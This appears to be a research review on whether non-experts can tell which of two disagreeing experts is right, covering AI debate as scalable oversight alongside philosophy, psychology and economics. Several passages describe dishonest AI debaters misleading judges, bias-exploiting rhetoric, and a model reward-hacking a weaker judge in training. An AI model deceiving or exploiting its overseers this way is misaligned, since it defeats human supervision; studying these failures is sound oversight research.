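# Can people reliably pick the true side when shown competing expert arguments?

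## The question and how experiments test it

Non-experts often have to settle a question by listening to experts who disagree. For example, a juror may hear two expert witnesses contradict each other, or a patient may get a second opinion that reverses the first. Psychologists and legal scholars have long run experiments on how often non-experts believe the right side. AI researchers have more recently started running them too, because people who supervise AI systems are increasingly in the same position.

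In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) report trying a few informal debates between specialists in theoretical computer science. One debate was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably the same. (P holds the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve quickly. BPP holds those that an algorithm can solve quickly if it may flip coins and occasionally err.) One specialist defended the accepted answer and the other lied. They could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but to no page that answered the question outright. A layperson who sat in misunderstood the question and, as a result, believed the liar. The honest specialist had no way of knowing about the misunderstanding, so an easy mistake went uncorrected.

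The layperson, replaced in some experiments by an AI model, is the *judge*, who hears the arguments and decides which answer is correct. The specialists are *debaters*, and each argues for an assigned answer. The honest debater argues for the true answer and the dishonest debater for a false one. This procedure is called a *debate*, and the difference in knowledge or skill between the debaters and the judge is the *expertise gap*.

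Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) established the standard design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They assigned the consultant the correct or incorrect answer at random, with equal probability, and let the judge ask questions for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. They also doubled the consultant's length limit so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument as a round of debate.

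### What would count as reliable

Whether judges "reliably" pick the true side depends on what they are compared with. The lowest baseline is chance, which is 50% when there are two answers. Judges who score 60% over enough questions are doing better than guessing, but that may be because of the arguments or because of what they already knew.

To separate the two, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also had their language-model judges answer the same questions without help. This baseline is hard to beat when the judge knows the subject, but easy when the judge has not seen the text that a question is about, because the judge can then only guess and almost any accurate quotation will help. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls the unaided judge a weak baseline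 for this reason. Kenton and colleagues therefore added an upper mark for such tasks, which is the accuracy of the same judge given the whole text. Michael and colleagues put their upper mark at about 92.5% rather than 100%, because their debaters thought some of the questions were ambiguous and a few of the official answers were wrong.

Comparing debate with consultancy, in which people hear from a single adviser, resembles ordinary life in that most people ask one expert, but the adviser is wrong half the time and few real experts are. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried, yet still thought consultancy was probably too easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say more bluntly that the comparison amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

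There are stronger versions of consultancy. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) used *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser has seen the other's. If debate does no better than double consultancy, the rebuttals have added nothing, and the judge has gained only from reading two cases side by side.

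The most demanding standard is that the judge should rarely be wrong even when the liar is good at lying.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

*Average accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts across all the questions and debaters in an experiment, while *worst-case accuracy* is the share when the dishonest side argues as well as possible. The two can differ greatly. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human advisers, judges were right 74% of the time, but advisers who argued for the false answer deceived them 40% of the time.

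Judges' average accuracy can stay the same even when they are open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by padding them or filling them with jargon. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was honest or dishonest. Suppose that judges get 60% of the plain debates right. They would get about 69% right with the trick on the honest side and about 51% with it on the dishonest side, so the average over both would still be 60%. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that rhetoric makes no difference, while a dishonest debater who knew the trick would use it every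 time. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so their figure describes the effect of selected tricks, which is relevant to the worst case, and not the effect of rhetoric in general.

No experiment observes the worst case directly. Irving and Askell warn that a study with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins and miss that practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Michael and colleagues concede that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters did not find. Accuracy against the best liar in a study is therefore an optimistic estimate of accuracy against the best possible liar.

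How much a judge's errors matter depends on the stakes and on whether anyone is training the debaters to win. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) distinguish settings where a few bad decisions do little damage from those where a handful of worst-case actions could be disastrous. A low error rate may be enough in the first kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. When no opponent criticised the solutions, approval kept rising after the share of correct answers began to fall. This kind of training pushes a model towards answers that exploit the judge's consistent errors, so a weakness that rarely shows up in a one-off test can come to decide many verdicts.

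Plain accuracy is also misleading when the answers are unbalanced. If 90% of the solutions a judge sees are correct, a judge who approves everything is 90% accurate without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts track the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. By convention, a judge who approves everything scores zero.

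Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to judge accuracy on different grounds. Imagine a judge who believes whatever a single adviser says. If the adviser happens to be truthful nine times in ten, the judge will be right nine times in ten, and there has been no oversight at all. They propose to measure how much better an adviser fares by arguing for the truth than by arguing for the falsehood:

score difference = log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the adviser argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the adviser argues for that)

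If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The credulous judge gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero. The measure is useful for finding out what a procedure would reward. It is less informative about how often a particular person will reach the right answer, so most experiments still report accuracy.

### Sixty per cent, starting from where?

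The starting point matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose 100 judges hear a debate on a question with two possible answers, and 60 of them finish with the correct one. The numbers below are invented, and the result is 60% in every row.

| Correct before the debate | Of these, still correct after | Wrong before the debate | Of these, correct after | Correct after, in all | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
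| 40 | 36 | 60 | 24 | 60 | +20 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 60 | +10 |
| 65 | 52 | 35 | 8 | 60 | −5 |

The judges who started at 65% accuracy were less accurate after the debate, because thirteen of them switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and only eight did the reverse. The judges who started at 50% gained ten percentage points. Since they started at chance, the whole gain needs explaining.

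Guessing alone could account for half of the apparent success of the group that began at 40%. If all 100 judges answered again by tossing a coin, without hearing a debate, on average 50 would be correct, a gain of ten points even though they had learned nothing. On average, tossing a coin would leave the middle group's accuracy unchanged and lower the last group's by fifteen points. The same effect occurs when only some judges guess. If accuracy began at *b* per cent and a share *r* of the judges give up their first answer and guess, the expected result is *b* + *r*(50 − *b*), which is higher than *b* whenever *b* is below 50. A debate that only confuses judges into guessing can therefore be expected to raise their accuracy if fewer than half were correct to begin with.

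This effect becomes extreme when researchers select people by their initial answers. If they recruit only people who are wrong, accuracy starts at 0% and any change of mind counts as progress. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to an AI adviser. When a correct adviser opposed judges who had begun wrong, accuracy rose from 0% to 74.7%. When an incorrect adviser opposed judges who had begun right, it fell from 100% to 49.3%. Neither change means much alone, because each group's accuracy could move in only one direction. But together they show that about 75% of judges switched when the opposing adviser was right and about 51% switched when it was wrong, so correct advisers were about 24 percentage points more likely to change a judge's mind.

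In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing again at random would have raised the debate group to 50% and left the consultancy group about where it was, so a little over half of the debate group's 16-point gain could have come without any help from the arguments. Comparing the final scores is safer, and debate leads by about nine points on that measure. A control group that answered twice with nothing in between would be an even better comparison.

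### Knowing the answer and keeping it from the judge

All of these measures need an answer key that the experimenter has and the judge does not. Irving and Askell list other requirements for a good test. The false answer has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge. The judge must also be able to check something. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless, because nothing they said could help the judge decide. And the complete argument for the truth should be too long to fit into the debate, or the honest debater can simply write it out. These requirements conflict, and experimenters have met them in different ways.

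Logic and arithmetic puzzles have the most certain answers, because the answers can be proved. But once somebody has found a short proof, the judge only has to follow it, and most expert disputes can't be settled that way. Detective stories are a little closer to those disputes. Liu and colleagues chose them because both debaters could work from the same fixed evidence, the evidence could be read in different ways, and the story still named a culprit. However, the "true" answer in a detective story is only what its author intended.

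Another method is to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, which only the debaters could read. In each turn a debater could quote up to 250 characters, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers chose questions that most readers had got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and that all readers had got right with unlimited time. Because the stories were invented, outside knowledge was little use, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by putting the odds between 45% and 55%. An expertise gap made by withholding evidence is called an *information asymmetry*. It is easy to control and produces clear results, but the judge could close it by reading the story for an hour, whereas no layperson can acquire a specialist's training that quickly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call the limitation artificial and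 argue that the gap should also come from differences in ability. Certified quotations are also unrealistic, because people outside the laboratory often disagree about what the evidence is.

Using obscure facts creates a more natural gap in knowledge between debater and judge. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). A strong AI model then argued both sides to people with no background in these topics. Rahman and colleagues used claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. The experimenter gives up some control in these designs, because judges may already know the answer or have an opinion on it, and the answer key is only as reliable as the experts who made it.

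Staged testimony, the usual method in mock-jury research, looks the most like a real dispute. Researchers script the testimony of opposing expert witnesses and build a flaw into one side's evidence, such as a study without a control group, so they know which side jurors should believe. But scripted witnesses cannot adapt to an opponent or a confused juror, and mock jurors' verdicts have no real consequences.

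Human debaters also reveal when they are lying, because lying takes longer than telling the truth. Michael and colleagues therefore withheld each round's speeches until both debaters had submitted theirs. Irving and Askell noticed a similar problem in a game where two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge could ruin the test by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent details quickly. This method relies on a human difficulty, so it may not help a judge against an AI system.

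### Why the question has become pressing for AI

People most want help with questions that have no answer key, and supervisors of AI systems face such questions more and more often. Developers train these systems partly on human judgements of their output. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for raters who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If the raters consistently err in the same direction, the model learns their error.

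Even when people could check AI systems' work in principle, its volume is a problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on code review at OpenAI, Trębacz warned that developers lose reliable control if the ability to verify code grows more slowly than the ability to produce it. Research may be harder to supervise than code. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems working on safety will produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate at all. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work *scalable oversight*. One proposed method is to have two AI systems argue opposite answers before a human judge and to train both on the verdict.

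## Three views on whether the true side wins

Writers on this question hold roughly three views. Some think that truth has an advantage, because most people recognise a good argument and a liar's opponent has a strong incentive to expose the lie. Others think that an outsider usually cannot tell which expert is right, because the dispute depends on matters that only experts can assess. A third group thinks that the result depends on the judge, and that debate makes good judges better but bad judges worse.

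### Why people might recognise the better argument

The psychological case for optimism comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *argumentative theory of reasoning*. They think humans evolved the ability to reason so that they could argue with each other, rather than to correct their own mistakes, as many psychologists have assumed. Reasoning lets people find reasons that will persuade others and assess the reasons that others give them.

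Mercier and Landemore's *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012) explains why such an ability would have been useful. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but anyone who believes everything is easy to manipulate. Listeners therefore consider how much they trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. Sperber calls these checks *epistemic vigilance*. The checks also lead people to reject true messages from speakers they have no particular reason to trust, but speakers can overcome this by giving reasons. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore her partner Martin if he merely tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he tells her that line A was not working this morning.

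If this is what reasoning is for, people should be worse at producing arguments than at evaluating them. Someone who wants to persuade gains nothing by thinking of points for the other side, so people mostly find arguments that favour their own opinion, a tendency psychologists call *myside bias*. People are also lazy when they argue, because it takes less effort to wait and see which objections an opponent raises than to prepare for every possible one. A listener loses out if she accepts a bad argument or rejects a good one, so Mercier expects listeners to be demanding but fair, even towards speakers they distrust. When two people talk through a disagreement, each corrects for the other's bias, and the opinion with the best defence, which is usually the best opinion available, gains influence.

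Mercier's best-known illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people who work alone say the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. They look for reasons why their answer must be right and never notice that it would make the bat only 90 cents more expensive. But in groups, a member who has solved a logical or mathematical problem can often convince the rest. Some ability to evaluate arguments also appears early. In one experiment that Mercier describes, three-year-olds heard two characters explain which way a dog had gone. The children tended to believe the character who had seen the dog go that way over the one who gave a circular argument.

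Still, these examples involve things the listener can easily understand. Sarah knows what a broken subway line is, and anyone can add up the prices of a bat and a ball. A person who is good at assessing everyday arguments may be unable to tell who is right when two toxicologists disagree about a dose.

The theory is also about people who argue with each other and want roughly the same thing. In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier (2025) concludes that discussion helps when group members disagree but have common incentives. Rival advocates don't share the judge's incentives, because each wants to win. Mercier and Landemore themselves observe that people in formal debates may care more about seeming articulate than about finding a good solution. A judge who only reads the arguments also can't respond to them. Mercier imagines Martin making his case to Sarah by text message and then losing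 access to his phone. Sarah thinks of counterarguments, hears no reply to them, and may end up more convinced that she was right.

The evidence from groups is also hard to interpret because people in a discussion exchange information as well as arguments, and either could improve their answers. Mercier and Landemore can rule out the exchange of information as the explanation for logic puzzles, where everyone starts with the same information, but they accept that existing studies cannot separate the two effects when people discuss politics.

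### Why competition might bring out the facts

Economists have a separate argument for optimism that does not require the judge to be good at evaluating arguments. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies a decision maker who gets information from people with a stake in the decision. These people "cannot lie but can conceal", as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) put it in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, because the decision maker can verify anything they present but they may choose to withhold information.

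Suppose a court has to decide how much money a business lost through a breach of contract. The true loss is £0, £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000, and the court considers all four equally likely. The claimant and the defendant both have accounts that prove the true figure. Each can withhold them but not alter them. If neither side produces them, the court awards the average, £15,000.

The claimant does better by producing the accounts when the true loss is £20,000 or £30,000, and the defendant does when it is £0 or £10,000. One of them always prefers the true figure to £15,000, so even a court that is neither clever nor suspicious learns the truth.

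The result changes if the defendant has no accounts. A trusting court then overpays whenever the loss is small, because the claimant stays silent and collects £15,000. A sceptical court can still work out the truth by asking why the claimant is silent. A claimant who had lost £30,000 would have proved it, so the loss must be £0, £10,000 or £20,000, which average £10,000. A claimant who had lost £20,000 would also have proved it rather than accept £10,000. That leaves £0 and £10,000, which average £5,000, and a claimant who had lost £10,000 would have proved that too. Silence therefore means that the loss was zero. Economists call this chain of inferences *unravelling*. The awards below are in thousands of pounds.

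| True loss | Claimant alone, trusting court | Claimant alone, sceptical court | Both parties, trusting court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Gentzkow and Kamenica state the general result that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties is generally not enough to achieve this when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Two debaters who argue for opposite answers are a good example of such opposed interests.

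Costs can prevent disclosure. If preparing the accounts cost £6,000, neither party would do so when the true loss was £10,000 or £20,000, because each would gain only £5,000. Kartik and colleagues show that adding another party can then leave the judge worse off, even when the two parties want opposite things. They assume that each party has different evidence, and that some may have none. A party with moderately good evidence pays to disclose it because the judge would otherwise assume something worse. If another party's evidence is likely to move the judge towards the truth anyway, disclosure is worth less, and the first party may decide to save the money. The judge then gains one source but gets less from the other. When concealing evidence costs money instead, an additional party makes the others disclose more, and the judge always benefits. Honda faced such a cost in 2015, when US regulators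 fined it $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

The most important assumption for expert disputes is that the judge can understand the evidence. A court can read a figure in a set of accounts, but two experts may agree on every measurement and disagree about what the measurements imply. Milgrom and Roberts give a reason to expect that the relevant facts will reach the judge, but not that the judge will understand them.

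### The debate game

AI researchers have tried to deal with that problem by making the two sides break their disagreement into pieces the judge can understand. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for training AI debaters on a human judge's verdicts. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and they learn by playing against each other many times.

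In this version of the game, debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to lie, and both may choose the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one debater a false answer instead, to test whether a liar could win. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and debaters should learn it with enough training.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a whole story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. The rules therefore have to make refuting one point enough, whereas competitive debaters usually lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's points unanswered. Irving and colleagues concede that judges may find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one misleading point, and the opponent exposes the misleading one, the judge may still be tempted to believe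 the moving one.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters don't need to discuss beaches, prices or the weather in February, because Alice would have used a stronger objection to Bali if she had one. Her failure to find one is evidence that there isn't one. The judge can therefore learn something from a short debate between strong players about the arguments they did not make. This reasoning depends on the debaters being good at choosing their best arguments.

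A mathematical example shows more exactly how a liar gets caught. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge doesn't want to test every number. The rules require Alice to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then has to divide the three, and she claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the two. She says one of them is 9 or 10 and the other is 11 or 12. Bob challenges the first pair, so Alice has to say which number is prime, and she picks 9. The judge divides 9 by 3 and sees that it isn't prime, so Alice loses.

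The judge only had to add a few small numbers and test one of them. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 divisions instead of four. At each step Alice's figures have to add up to her earlier claim, so the error is always in one half or the other, and Bob has to know which. If neither debater can find the faulty step, the method fails. Researchers call such a case an *obfuscated argument*.

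Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of computational complexity. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that works in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. By itself H can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater may give it a solution to check, it can answer the questions in NP, such as whether a large Sudoku grid can be completed. With two debaters, H can decide statements of the form

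∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means that Alice has an argument x for which H accepts her answer to question q, whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further exchange adds a layer to the formula. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can give H the right answer to any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. One example is finding the perfect move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

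In the original scheme, the honest debater might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. For a question of size 50, an exponential count such as 2⁵⁰ is about a thousand trillion steps, while a polynomial count such as 50² is 2,500.

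These results apply to perfect debaters and a judge that never makes a mistake on the step in front of it. Irving and colleagues call them analogies, and say that whether lying is harder in any given setting is an empirical question. Language models could not yet hold a proper debate in 2018, so the researchers tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole picture then each named a digit and took turns revealing three pixels each. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates.

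The liar's tactics and the available evidence both affected these results. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel games. When the liar did have to commit, most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest player could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

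### An outsider usually cannot tell

Philosophers tend to be less optimistic. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and lacks the time, money or ability to become one. Scientists often judge each other by comparing a colleague's opinions with their own, but the novice can't do this because he has no opinions on the subject, or none that he trusts.

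Some philosophers think people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this does not help a novice when two experts disagree, because he may have some reason to believe each expert but cannot believe both.

Listening to the experts' arguments may not settle the matter either. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice may be able to find out. Experts' arguments contain many esoteric statements. Even if the novice accepted them, he would still need expertise to judge how strongly they supported the conclusion. The two experts will often disagree about both the statements and the strength of the support. So in most cases, the novice can't become justified in believing a conclusion by following the argument for it.

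A layperson may be able to find indirect evidence about which expert is more likely to be right. Goldman examines five sources of such evidence.

The arguments themselves are one source of evidence, even when the novice can't follow them. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages to answer back, this suggests that the first expert knows more. But the novice can't tell whether the answers are any good. He may also take quick, fluent replies as a sign of knowledge, though skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people will pay for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

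The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side. This works only if they have formed their opinions at least partly independently, as Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The weight of their combined opinion is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

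Suppose that X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first fraction is then 4, and a novice who started at even odds should become 80% confident. If Y is equally good and completely independent, the second fraction is also 4, so the product is 16 and the novice should be about 94% confident. But if Y simply believes whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1, and the novice should stay at 80%, no matter how many such followers there are. The fraction is still 1 even if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right. Novices rarely know enough about how experts formed their opinions to work out these fractions, especially when the numbers of experts on each side are close.

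Credentials and other experts' opinions of the two rivals are a third kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because universities and professional bodies certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that those institutions consider fundamental. If the whole field is mistaken, a qualification shows only that its holder has learned the mistake. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had many credentials but much less expertise.

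Novices often find it easiest to learn about experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations had paid for the research, 38% of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when drug companies had paid. If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, the novice should trust the other more. But often both have something to gain, and a bias that an entire field shares is hard for outsiders to detect.

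Goldman thinks that the experts' track records may be the best evidence. Novices who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge some past ones, because an esoteric statement, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, or checkable by anyone. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. Novices can also tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. But they seldom know the records of the particular experts in front of them. A juror, for example, has no opportunity to find out how often each witness has been right.

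Goldman concludes that the novice's position is often daunting but not hopeless. Others think he is too generous. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers cases where every available expert may be biased, or where nobody knows which ones are, and suggests that such cases are the norm. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If he is right, a novice could correctly identify the better expert and still have little reason to believe that expert's conclusion. But a study that found experts no better than chance on one kind of question would not show the same for all questions, and as the eclipse example shows, some experts are right almost every time.

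### When every argument sounds convincing

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander came to a similar conclusion from his own reading. A friend had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting a valid argument's conclusion, however unwelcome. Alexander thinks many people are better off without this skill.

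As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world, and found him completely convincing. Then he read the historians' rebuttals, which were just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. Other unorthodox writers persuaded him too, although their theories contradicted Velikovsky's and each other's. He decided that a clever enough writer could persuade him of anything about ancient history, and that the sensible response was to ignore the arguments and stay with what most historians believe.

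Alexander's reasoning is the same as Goldman's about followers. A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions are more likely than false ones to have convincing arguments. If both are equally likely to have them, the listener should not change his mind. Someone who gave Velikovsky a 1% chance of being right before reading him should still give him 1% afterwards. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and distrusts it mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for misleading arguments.

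This is one man's experience, and he was reading books one at a time rather than watching their authors debate. Irving and colleagues would expect a debate to push the ratio above 1, because an opponent can expose a false argument. But Alexander did read the opponents, and he found each reply as convincing as the last. He could judge how coherent an argument was but had no independent way to check its evidence.

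### Can novices do better?

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is bound to be blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman, despite his own doubts, thinks this goes too far. A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a belief can still have grounds to think those reasons are good, or better than a rival's. For example, a patient who knows no pharmacology can notice that one doctor's treatments usually work. If some experts have proved themselves, it is also reasonable to expect that the people they trained are competent, and to listen when those proven experts vouch for others.

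John Pollock, a philosopher who worked on probability, defended counting experts. He suggested that a novice without evidence to the contrary may assume that the experts' opinions are independent of one another, given the truth about the disputed claim. Every additional expert then counts as new evidence. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often pick up opinions from the same teachers and colleagues, and that novices know this. The two men agree on the mathematics but disagree about what a novice should assume when he knows nothing about how the experts reached their views. Pollock's assumption is reasonable for two laboratories on different continents that ran separate experiments, but much less so for two students of the same professor.

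A novice can try to assess the issue itself or the people who testify about it. Goldman and most of those who followed him chose to assess the people, because experts' training puts them far ahead of novices on the issue. More recently, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing the people reliably leads anyone from doubt to a better-justified judgement.

The debate game can let the judge assess the issue itself, or at least one small part of it. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference. Both accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether it follows that the free functor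 is unique. The judge can follow this logic without knowing what a functor is. The judge doesn't have to assess the esoteric premises, which Goldman's novice couldn't do, as long as at least one debater is honest and would have challenged a false premise. It is unclear how many real disputes can be reduced in this way. A disagreement about whether a drug is safe may depend on a specialist's sense of which of two studies is more trustworthy, with no simple inference for the judge to check.

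### It depends on the judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving later wrote with Askell, describes debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. Some judges will correct for their biases once someone points them out. Others can check a fact but wouldn't know which one to check. An honest debater can help both reach answers they couldn't have found alone. But some judges may welcome any statement that supports what they already think, and refuse to listen when the other side explains why the evidence is bad. Debaters who train to please these judges will learn to appeal to their prejudices, and the judges may end up further from the truth than if they had heard no debate.

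Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. They say this model is only an intuition and could be wrong in two ways. There might be a wide middle range in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even very good judges would fall below it on many of them. They don't claim to know which side of the threshold most people are on.

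Irving and colleagues had already raised this idea in the original 2018 proposal. They argued that the PSPACE result implies some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' own capabilities would limit debate. They worried that humans might not reach that level because of *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument when its conclusion seems believable, whether or not the logic is sound. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects.

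*Condorcet's jury theorem*, which Irving and Askell mention as a reason to consider teams of judges, gives a simple case of threshold behaviour. According to the theorem, a majority vote among independent judges exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals have. If each of 11 judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. The threshold is exactly 50%. However, the theorem requires the judges' errors to be independent, and people who share a misconception tend to make the same errors. It also covers only voting, so it can't show that debate itself has a threshold.

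If the outcome depends on the judge's ability, it may be possible to find or train better judges. In his research on forecasting, Philip Tetlock identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' results for a year or more. Irving and Askell hope that there are similarly skilled "superjudges" of debates. They leave open whether someone who judges debates well in one field would do so in another. This matters because supervisors will need judges for questions on which nobody can check the verdict.

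The threshold view is hard to test because whenever debate misleads a judge, an experimenter can conclude that the judge was below the threshold. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need to measure judging ability before the debate, or vary something that affects it, and predict the outcome.

### Five points of disagreement

On all three views, the true side sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Mercier does not expect a weak argument to overcome a strong conviction, and Goldman does not think novices are always helpless. The views differ on how common the conditions that favour the true side are, and their disagreements are about five factors that experimenters can vary.

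One disagreement is over how much the judge can check. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to reduce most disputes to a step the judge can verify, while Goldman expects novices to be unable to check most of the important steps. Another is over how much presentation matters. If listeners are as demanding as Mercier thinks, polish and confidence should not keep a bad argument persuasive for long, but Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests that a skilled writer can make a false claim sound as good as a true one.

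Similarly, a wider expertise gap lets the honest debater teach the judge more, but it also makes the dishonest debater's false claims harder for the judge to catch. Prior beliefs can also help or hurt, since the vigilance that protects people from false claims may stop them from accepting a true one that contradicts what they think.

The last is complexity. The prime-number game needs only about 30 steps to search a billion numbers. It works because Bob can always tell which half contains the lie, but he may not be able to tell on a hard enough question.

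## Group discussion of problems with a provable answer

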